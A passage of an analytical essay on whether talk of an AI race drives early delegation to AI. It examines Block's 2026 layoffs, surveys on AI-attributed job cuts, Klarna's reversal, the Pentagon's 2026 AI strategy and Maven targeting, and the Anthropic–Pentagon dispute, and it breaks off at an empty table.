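Critics thought the last of these was the main reason for the cuts. *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’ Critics Blame ‘AI-Washing.’* (Small, 2026) reported that Block's staff had grown from 3,835 to 12,430 between 2019 and 2022, and that its shares had fallen 40% since early 2025. According to The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI*, Block had capped its staff at 12,000 in November 2023, well before it could have attributed much to AI. The entertainment site Baller Alert, summarizing reporting by Business Insider and others in *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, lists about 1,000 job cuts in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025.

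Within hours of the announcement, Dorsey conceded part of this, writing on X that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic because he had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App. He said the company had corrected this mistake in mid-2024. There were also signs of ordinary waste. CTech quoted a critic who calculated that Block kept 16 cents of each dollar of gross profit, compared with 41 at PayPal and 53 at Adyen, two other payments companies. In September 2025, Block spent $68.1 million on a staff party.

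Ahuja responded to the charge of over-hiring by pointing to gross profit (revenue less the direct costs of providing the service) per employee. It had stayed at about $500,000 from 2019 through the years of rapid hiring, then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. The projected 2026 increase is weak evidence, because most of it would come from the job cut itself. Block was aiming for $12.2 billion of gross profit that year, which is about $2 million each for 6,000 people but would have been $1.2 million each for 10,000.

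The earlier figures weaken the critics' case, though. If gross profit per employee held steady while staff tripled, gross profit must have tripled too. By the end of 2025 gross profit per employee was twice its 2019 level, so on this measure Block was leaner than before the hiring boom. Over-hiring explains why Block had been trimming staff since 2024, but it doesn't explain as well why, after two years, the company suddenly cut more than four times as many people as in either earlier round.

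### A memo from 2028

Investors had spent that week arguing about AI and jobs. On Sunday 22 February, four days before Dorsey's letter, a small firm called Citrini Research published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the memo, in which American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%. Companies have replaced office workers with AI to widen their margins and spent the savings on more AI, which replaces more workers, until the people who used to buy things and pay mortgages no longer can. The preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction".

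On Monday shares in many of the companies it mentioned fell sharply. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reported that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%, and that IBM lost 13%, its worst day since 2000. The Edge Singapore reported falls of at least 6% for DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

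The memo was only partly responsible for the falls in share prices. On the same Monday, the AI company Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM machines. That announcement explains IBM's fall better than the memo does. Investors were also worried about trade policy, and the writer Nassim Taleb had warned of bankruptcies among software companies. The falls in DoorDash and American Express are better evidence of the memo's effect, because Citrini had singled out food delivery and credit cards as businesses in trouble. Citrini had published no new facts about either company, so anyone who sold because of the memo was reacting to a story, or to the expectation that other investors would react to it, much like the depositors at Merton's bank.

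In a detailed reply to the memo, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, noted that advertised jobs for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier and that daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable". It also argued that replacing office workers on the scale Citrini described would need so much computing power that its price would rise until people were cheaper again. AI has become much more capable since February, so the first two points are less reliable now, but the price of computing power still limits how fast companies can delegate work to AI.

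Block's shares, by contrast, rose after its letter. They had closed at $54.53 on 26 February, and Kurtenbach (2026), in *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*, reported that they reached nearly $69 that evening and were still up more than 20% before trading opened the next day. This rise and Monday's falls could both follow from a belief that AI can replace office workers, which would give an investor reason to sell companies that depend on those workers as customers and to buy a company that has stopped paying them. But investors had simpler reasons to buy Block. On the same evening it reported that gross profit had grown 24%, and it forecast a 54% rise in operating profit for 2026. If Block could cut two-fifths of its staff without losing customers, it would also be worth more whatever reason it gave for the cuts.

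No evidence connects the memo to Block's decision. By Dorsey's account, the leadership decided on the cut in the weeks after the holidays, and he had written to the board to explain it. Block would also have struggled to arrange 4,000 departures in several countries in four days. At most, the memo made investors more willing to accept AI as the explanation, but nobody has measured whether it did.

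### Nine months later

The table shows Block's results before and after the cut. Adjusted operating income is what remains after subtracting running costs such as wages, but not some charges, including the cost of the restructuring.

| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth on a year earlier | Adjusted operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | $2.29bn | 9% | $466m |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | $2.54bn | 14% | $550m |
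| Jul–Sep 2025 | $2.66bn | 18% | $480m |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | $2.87bn | 24% | $588m |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | $2.91bn | 27% | $728m |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | $3.17bn | 25% | $864m |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | $3.24bn | 22% | $923m |

Block's growth sped up throughout 2025, while it still had more than 10,000 people, and has slowed a little since it cut them, so the cut did not obviously help or harm sales. Adjusted operating income in the third quarter of 2026 was $443 million higher than a year earlier. Block expects the restructuring to save $800–900 million a year, or a little over $200 million a quarter, which would account for about half of the increase. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the increase almost entirely to Cash App's lending, which is hard to reconcile with savings of that size. Block had spent about $495 million on the restructuring by September, which the expected savings would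 recover in around seven months.

Lending adds to gross profit but also to bad debts, which the gross profit figure leaves out. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, reported that losses on loans and transactions rose 65.6%, to $601.7 million. The increase, about $240 million, equals some two-fifths of the growth in gross profit. New consumer loans grew by only 40%. The growth in lending and its losses has little to do with AI replacing staff, which is a reason not to read the company's good year as proof of Dorsey's thesis.

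The remaining engineers' output is more direct evidence. Block reported in its *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in May, that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to its live software as in January, and that the share of changes that caused an incident had fallen by more than 70% in a year. Builderbot, an internal AI system, was making 15% of the changes, with a person deciding only whether to release them. By June, according to Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), AI agents were helping to write and review nearly all changes.

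These are Block's own measures, and it chose which ones to publish. A software change can be a new product or a corrected typo, and AI tools make small changes quick to make, so 2.5 times as many changes does not mean 2.5 times as much work. The fall in incidents is harder to dismiss, because a company that had sacked too many engineers and relied on weak tools would expect more incidents. Block did not yet have the gain in output in February, but it seems to have achieved it soon afterwards, at least in engineering.

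Block's spending on product development fell by much less than its headcount. A Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), put that spending at $636 million in the third quarter, down 11% on a year earlier, although the company as a whole had lost about 40% of its people. Part of the difference may be due to more expensive engineers, since Ahuja had said that Block would keep hiring senior AI specialists, and part to the cost of running AI. Other departments may also have lost more people than product development did.

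Block has rehired hardly anyone. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reported that about four people had returned within weeks, one of whom had lost the job through what managers called a clerical error. On 4 November, the day after it reported good third-quarter results, Block cut more jobs in customer operations, risk operations and training, without saying how many. The notice to staff mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not name AI. In February Dorsey had justified a single large cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust.

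The shares closed that day at $87.63, according to SmartArena's *Block* (2026). That was about 61% above their price before the February letter and roughly recovered their losses since early 2025.

### What executives tell surveys

To find out how common cuts like Block's are, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives around the world in December 2025 for a Harvard Business Review article, *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (2026). Of these executives, 39% said their organisation had made small or moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% said it had made large ones, and another 29% said it was hiring fewer people than usual. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI already in use.

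If these figures are right, most companies had dismissed people to replace them with systems that were not yet doing their jobs. But it's hard to believe that a fifth of companies had made large cuts for this or any other reason. Two months later, Kurtenbach still described American layoffs as at relatively healthy levels.

Researchers from Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond got a much milder answer from about 750 American finance chiefs. About 44% expected to cut some jobs because of AI during 2026, but the expected cuts came to only about 0.4% of all jobs, or roughly 500,000 across the economy. In a survey by KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, only 9% of respondents planned cuts because of AI.

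The surveys disagree partly because they measured different things. Counting firms makes job cuts look widespread even when few jobs are lost. If 44% of firms cut jobs and the total is 0.4% of jobs, the average cut at those firms is about 1% of staff, which many companies lose in a month through people leaving. In a count of firms, a company that made a cut that small counts the same as Block.

The phrase "in anticipation of AI" can also be interpreted broadly. Suppose a retailer cuts 3% of its head office staff to meet a budget and buys some AI software in the same quarter. An executive could later say honestly that the company had made a modest cut in anticipation of AI. If asked beforehand whether the company planned to cut jobs because of AI, an executive would probably say no. People tend to find reasons for decisions after making them, and by December 2025 AI was the reason investors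 most wanted to hear. For this reason alone, I expect questions about past cuts to turn up more cuts attributed to AI than questions about planned ones.

The respondents also differ. A finance chief has a budget that includes headcount, so somebody can check whether the answer was wrong. A general executive answering questions about AI has probably thought a lot about AI strategy but may never have seen the staffing figures. The finance chiefs are therefore the better guide to the size of the cuts. Davenport and Srinivasan are more useful on motive, because so few of their executives credited large cuts to working AI systems, even though that answer would have been more flattering.

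Even so, the survey does not show that competitors influenced the job cuts. An executive can cut staff early because they expect the company's own software to improve, without considering competitors. That would not be pre-emptive delegation, and a company that dismisses people before the software can do their work has not yet delegated anything to it.

### Layoffs and missing jobs

Counts of actual layoffs are lower still. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people employers ordinarily dismiss each month. The total is also well below the 500,000 that the finance chiefs' answers implied for 2026 alone, though much of that reduction could come from leaving jobs unfilled.

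Nobody can check these attributions, and they can overstate or understate AI's role. If Goldman included all of Block's 4,000 jobs, they make up about 2% of its total, and they would not have been counted if Dorsey's letter had blamed over-hiring instead of AI. *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) cites a January 2026 report by Oxford Economics that many layoffs chief executives blamed on AI really came from earlier over-hiring. Other companies avoid mentioning AI for fear of upsetting staff and customers. Block's notice of 4 November didn't mention it. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) counts about 196,000 technology workers laid off in 2026 by late October, for any cause.

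The bigger change may be in hiring. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap comes from people companies never hired. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

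The researchers offered AI as a possible cause, but the decline began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when AI could do little office work without constant help. Companies like Block had also hired far too many people in 2021 and 2022 and would have slowed hiring anyway. Still, expectations about AI could have affected hiring before the technology itself did. An employer who thinks that a junior analyst's job will vanish in three years has a reason not to fill it now. The managers in Merritt and colleagues' study reacted in much this way to the video about job losses.

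### Whether cutting early pays

Block's job cuts quickly saved it 4,000 salaries, and it kept its customers. That would also have been true if the cuts had only corrected over-hiring. Finding out whether AI made the difference would require a good comparison with companies that cut as deeply without AI tools, and none exists.

A survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which Angelo cited in February, found that AI had not yet had a major effect on their companies' operations. The survey predates most of what AI agents did in 2026. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, 39% of business leaders said that they had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those thought that they had made the wrong decisions about the redundancies. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it has an interest in reporting bad planning, but the figure suggests that regret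 is common.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known company to have partly reversed course. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna largely stopped hiring, and its staff fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mostly because it did not replace people who left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that service quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

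Klarna kept its AI assistant, and by late 2025 was crediting it with the work of more than 850 agents, so the common claim that AI failed there goes too far. The company reversed its decision to employ almost no human agents alongside the assistant. The case also shows how a premature announcement can mislead other companies. From February 2024, competitors could cite Klarna as evidence that AI had replaced 700 people, and the correction in May 2025 received much less publicity. A rival that dismissed its own agents in between would have been acting on a claim that Klarna later qualified.

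Reversing the job cuts was fairly cheap for Klarna because customer service agents are easy to recruit and train. It would be more expensive for Block, whose dismissed engineers and risk analysts understood systems that took years to build. In the two-firm model, adoption gradually returns to its earlier level after a scare if reversing it is cheap, and otherwise stays where the scare left it.

### Fear of rivals, a good excuse or better tools

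Block may have cut jobs in expectation of what AI would do, used AI as an excuse for a decision made for other reasons, or responded reasonably to software that could do the work. I think all three explanations are partly true, and each would have left different evidence inside the company.

If the tools were already good enough, records from 2025 would show work moving from people to software before the dismissals, and the cuts would be deepest where the most work had moved. Block has offered evidence of this for engineering and for one credit-risk model, built in a fraction of the quarter it would usually take, but none for its lawyers, recruiters or marketing staff. If AI was a pretext for cuts already planned, there should be an earlier plan to shrink the company to around 6,000 people. Block's cap of 12,000 employees and its layoffs in 2024 and 2025 show that it was already cutting,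 but none of them points to a target near 6,000.

Fear of rivals is the hardest of the three to detect, because it might have changed only the date of the cut. Dorsey told the podcast that he did not want to make the cut with "our backs against a wall". This suggests that he thought Block would have to make it eventually, and that without the prediction about other companies he might have waited a year to see whether the tools worked. The best evidence would be his detailed note to the board, which Block has not published. It would point to fear if it discussed competitors' costs, and to capability if it discussed test results from Goose.

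A researcher could learn more from many companies than from one. They could ask the executives in Davenport and Srinivasan's study who had cut jobs in anticipation of AI whether they were anticipating what their own software would do or what their competitors would do. Following those companies for two years would show how many rehired, turned to contractors or left the work undone. If AI was an excuse for the cuts, the companies should make little use of it and rehire few people, because they didn't need those workers. Cuts made out of fear should be reversed more often, as Klarna's were.

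The first of the four tests is whether Dorsey believed his own claims. There is good evidence that he believed the one about AI tools. Block started building Goose in early 2024, two years before the letter, so the claim is unlikely to have been just an excuse for the cuts. But only his own statements show that he believed most companies would follow within a year. It is also unclear whether that belief changed the decision. Over-hiring and a weak share price would probably have led to some cuts in 2026 anyway, and the new tools probably made the cut larger. If the expectation about rivals mattered, it mostly made the cut happen sooner.

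Block did delegate some work to software. Builderbot changes live software with little help, though a person still approves each release. But the count of 4,000 lost jobs overstates how much the company handed to machines. Dorsey also announced "extreme focus" on four projects in his letter, so some of the work presumably stopped, and Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining staff would have to do more in the short run.

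The last question is whether the letter led other companies to do what it forecast. Dorsey's forecast runs until February 2027, and most companies have not made cuts on Block's scale. If half of American companies had cut 40% of their staff, tens of millions of people would have lost their jobs. Dorsey could still claim he was right, because "similar structural changes" might mean almost any reorganisation that a company links to AI.

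His example could spread in two ways. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, told Fortune that "competitive forces may induce others to follow suit" once a few companies start. For that to happen, rivals would have to lose business to Block because its costs are lower, and no one has yet documented a case. The example can spread faster through the share price. Other chief executives saw a company gain a fifth in value overnight after announcing that AI had replaced two-fifths of its staff. That gives them an incentive to make similar cuts, whether they have AI tools that work or just need an excuse for layoffs.

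By August, Dorsey was saying that other businesses could copy Block's approach, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026). This autumn Block launched Builderlab, a platform that sells its internal AI tools to other companies, and it expects its first direct revenue from AI tools in the last quarter of 2026. Dorsey's company can therefore now make money if other companies act on the forecast he made in February, when he had little to gain from their taking it seriously beyond looking far-sighted.

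## The Pentagon's 2026 strategy for adopting AI

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the American armed forces that they were in a race and ordered them to hand work to AI. He did both in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum (Department of War, 2026). President Trump had renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War in September 2025. Unlike most people who make race claims, Hegseth could back his with deadlines and money.

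Hegseth wrote that AI would redefine military affairs over the next decade and called this "a race". He mentioned "adversaries" and "the enemy" but named no country, and he gave no estimate of how fast anyone else was adopting AI, though a classified annex may contain one. He also wrote that the United States was ahead and had to build on its lead. Americans who believed in the missile gap thought their country was behind, so satellite photographs could prove them wrong. Evidence that a rival lagged wouldn't contradict Hegseth, who already assumed an American lead.

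### What Hegseth ordered

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, but officials also use it to mean getting several offices to agree. Hegseth didn't say which he meant.

On either reading, Hegseth decided in advance whether speed is worth the risk, although the answer depends on what the system does. His rule covers both a system that drafts travel claims and one that ranks targets. Suppose a month of testing would catch a serious fault in one in ten new systems. A fault in the system that drafts travel claims would do little harm, so the testing may not be worth the delay. A fault in the one that ranks targets could kill people, so the testing may be worth the delay unless a war is under way.

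He ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with six months to produce a first demonstration. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. An officer who approves a plan drawn up by software has delegated the planning, even if officers still make the final decision, as the term "decision support" implies. Another project, GenAI.mil, is to give all three million of the department's staff access to commercial AI models.

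Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". His list of areas with "blockers" to eliminate includes testing and certification. He may have meant removing whatever slows testing down, or removing testing that slows everything else, and the board has the power to do either.

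The department's AI office was to measure how fast each project deployed its systems, and future funding was to depend mainly on how much people used a system and what it did for the mission. Abou-Elias and Hartung objected in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that this measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability. That is a little unfair, since the effect on the mission counts too. But usage is much easier to count, and an office whose budget depends on usage has a reason to use AI where it doesn't help.

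Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a funding review. This could be a sensible way to learn, since a system's failure does less harm in an exercise than in a real operation. The requirement would lead to pre-emptive delegation if units kept AI in their plans regardless of how it performed in the exercises.

Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" terms into every AI services contract, so that suppliers could not forbid any use the law allows.

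### The same race with more safeguards

The main earlier rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, or Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It has never banned weapons that choose their own targets. According to the department's account of a 2023 revision, the directive is meant to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, and some weapons need an extra review by senior officials before development and again before use. Hegseth did not mention the directive in January, but it is department policy rather than law, so it is the kind of rule his board can waive.

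In October 2024 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* in a speech to military officers. Much of the speech was similar to what Hegseth has said. Sullivan said the United States had to deploy AI faster than its rivals and might have the best team but "lose because we didn't put it on the field". He wanted the newest systems in use soon after companies developed them. But he argued that safeguards would speed adoption, because people are slower to try a system if they doubt it is safe. Early railways, he said, could run faster trains once they had safety standards.

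Trump replaced Biden's memorandum in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The table compares the three policies.

| | Biden, October 2024 | Hegseth, January 2026 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | The United States must deploy AI faster than its rivals | "Speed wins" | Competitors deploy AI with "little regard" for human oversight |
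| Testing | Government-wide rules on risk, which Sullivan expected to speed adoption | Covered by the campaign against "blockers" | Standard testing methods due within 120 days |
| Human control | "Effective and appropriate human oversight" | Not mentioned | Commanders remain accountable; Directive 3000.09 to be updated within 90 days |

All three policies rest on the claim that AI is a race, so that claim cannot explain why their safeguards differ. The change of government explains more of the difference. In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to remove barriers to AI, and that December he sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard for civilian AI, where no enemy army is involved. His officials would probably have cut the military rules too, whatever they thought about foreign rivals.

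The race claim changes the argument inside the department. An official who wants another month of tests would normally have to defend a rule, but after Hegseth's memorandum has to explain why soldiers should wait. Hegseth said in a speech that barriers in areas such as testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. This framing resembles the discursive closure that Leonardi and Jackson found in the Qwest merger, because it turns a question about one system into a question about the race. Finding out whether officials have given way would require a list of the board's waivers, with the tests it dropped and the reasons.

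By June, Trump's government had restored some safeguards, at least on paper, in a national security memorandum on AI. Nguyen and Horowitz assess it separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it requires both speed and safeguards. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but doubts that anyone would trust this White House to carry it out. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), calls its promises on civil liberties "lip service".

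Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, criticised Trump for naming no office to make sure that AI systems are reliable, and for requiring new models within a month. The published text does not quite support either criticism, since Trump gave the defence secretary and the intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit testing methods, and the 30-day rule is Hegseth's. Their criticism about money is better supported, because Trump made the planned AI test range depend on whatever funds Congress provides.

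### Iran and the missed deadlines

The largest known delegation of decisions to AI in 2026 came in the war with Iran, which began at the end of February. American commanders used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted messages into one picture of the battlefield. Kane and Chaudhry report that the commanders also used Anthropic's model Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven supported strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense.

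A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Seven people working around the clock could spend ten minutes on each. A large headquarters could manage that, so the pace does not prove that nobody checked. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a person still orders each strike. The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military one. Journalists found destroyed civilian buildings, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed overreliance on AI for errors and civilian deaths. Testing that charge would require records of individual strikes, because people also chose wrong targets before they had such software.

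So the Pentagon case passes the third of the four tests, whether anyone delegated decisions to AI. The evidence is weaker on the second, whether the claim changed the decision. The war began only seven weeks after Hegseth's memorandum, and Maven grew out of a project that the department started in 2017. In March the deputy defence secretary decided to give Maven permanent funding (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026), but every regional command was already using it. An older race claim may have mattered more, since the officials who founded the 2017 project cited the need to keep ahead of increasingly capable adversaries as one reason for it.

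Maven also shows how the military can delegate more to software without changing the rules on autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, so that the directive would cover it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A commander could therefore keep a person at the trigger, as the rules intend, while software does nearly all the work of choosing what to fire at.

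The department often missed the deadlines set in the memorandum. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the pace-setting projects did not give their first demonstrations in July as planned, and by mid-August officials had made no statement about their progress. In January Hegseth promised that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, would join GenAI.mil that month, but it arrived on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. In June the department announced that its use of AI had risen by 1,775%, or nearly nineteenfold, but Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, noted that fewer than half its employees used it and that nobody could say whether the work was any good.

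The Pentagon has continued to delegate more to AI, and officials do not always justify this by pointing to rivals. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that by September staff were using Maven for logistics and budgeting data, and that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. In October the department began a trial in which AI will manage the classification of secret information. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) quotes officials who blamed "dysfunction" in the old procedures, a reason that would hold without any race. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command disclosed the same month that it had planned an entire network-defence team of AI agents.

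The Pentagon's rhetoric has moved faster than its projects. In November it renamed its AI office the "Super Intelligence Office", but Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported that the office's mission had not changed. Hegseth had also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. He named the project after Agincourt, where English longbows beat a larger French army in 1415, though Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, noted that France went on to win the war. The command is supposed to start work by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires an act of Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers to it if Congress did not act.

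### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, had worked with American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its contracts forbade two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department demanded in the autumn of 2025 that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's memorandum later extended this demand to every supplier.

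Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not foreseen what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that his many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to drop the remaining restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from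 doing business with it.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government's whole justification was four pages long and that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to hear the case, and Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the court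 probably will.

The dispute bears on the first test, whether Hegseth believed his own claim. Someone convinced that speed decides everything would hesitate to throw out a supplier whose product he had just praised. Horowitz asked what the United States gains by losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. Hegseth's defenders can answer that a supplier who might refuse during a war also threatens speed. That answer is less convincing because Anthropic could not have refused. Lin found it undisputed that once the military had installed Claude, the company had no access to it and could neither switch it off nor see how soldiers were using it. Hegseth may well believe that there is a race, but he put his authority over a supplier ahead of speed when the two conflicted.

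War seems to have influenced the judges more than talk of a race did. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed one company's financial losses against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

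### Deterrence and its critics

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a March 2026 debate between two teams of Harvard students on American AI strategy, including Hegseth's memorandum. The strategy's defenders argued that falling behind is the greatest danger and that moving first is the best way to deter an enemy, so an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. They also argued that the makers of artillery and rifles get no veto over how their weapons are used. Their opponents replied that speed alone does not make a country secure, and that AI could outgrow the institutions meant to govern it.

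The argument from deterrence depends on a frightened rival holding back. Khrushchev expected this when he boasted about Soviet missiles, but the United States built more of its own. If rivals respond to faster American adoption of AI by speeding up too, the United States gets less warning time and no lasting lead. Some rivals may be too far behind to respond, but then the United States can take time for testing without losing its lead.

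Enemies' actual use of AI is a better argument for delegation than claims about a race. In Ukraine, both armies fly drones that can steer themselves onto a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. An army that insists on a human pilot until the last second will lose its drones when they are jammed. This supports delegating particular tasks that soldiers have already shown to be worth delegating, but not a 30-day deadline for every new model.

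Abou-Elias and Hartung compare the enthusiasm for AI with earlier promises about weapons. Officials credited precision weapons with the victory over Iraq in 1991, and manufacturers claimed that one laser-guided bomb would destroy one target. Congressional auditors later found that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones. The example shows that officials oversell new weapons, but oversold weapons can still be useful, and guided bombs have since become standard.

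Kane and Chaudhry accept that the old rules had to be removed. They think military advantage goes to whoever uses a technology most widely, rather than to whoever fields the newest version first, and that hurried testing discourages wide use. Soldiers who do not know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and bypass it. The crash engineers in the Piston Group did much the same when they could not find the errors in CrashLab's files. The error rates that Kane and Chaudhry cite come from a 2025 test of models that are now obsolete, but better models still fail in ways that testing has to find.

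### Suppliers and other armies

The race claim has become truer for the companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. On 1 May, after the break with Anthropic, the department raised the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. Anthropic had refused alone, and the military got AI elsewhere. The Hollywood writers kept their limits because one contract bound every major studio. No such agreement binds AI companies, so each can reasonably say that if it refuses, a competitor will accept. Anthropic's example may also make the next company less willing to refuse, although a final court victory for Anthropic would weaken that effect.

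It is unclear whether any foreign military has cited the American programme as a reason for its own. Israel and Ukraine were using AI to find targets well before January 2026, under pressure from their own wars. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, raises the concern that speed will crowd out human judgement, and does not treat the American example as a reason to catch up. Armed forces may see it differently. An officer elsewhere who wants more money for AI can now point to 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is stronger evidence than anything Hegseth wrote. An army that copied the Americans for that reason would be responding to AI's use in war, and would probably have done so without the memorandum.

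## The United States and China: does talk of a race create one?

Hegseth named no rival in his memorandum, but Americans who call AI a race usually mean a race with China. Some believe that Beijing is trying to build AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, and that whoever gets there first will dominate everyone else. Others mean a contest over whose chips and models the rest of the world buys, or over which country puts AI to work faster. The belief about AGI has alarmed people most, and it has the weakest evidence.

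### Who said there was a race

In 2017 China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The table lists some of the best-known claims of a race since then.

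| Date | Who | What they claimed | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
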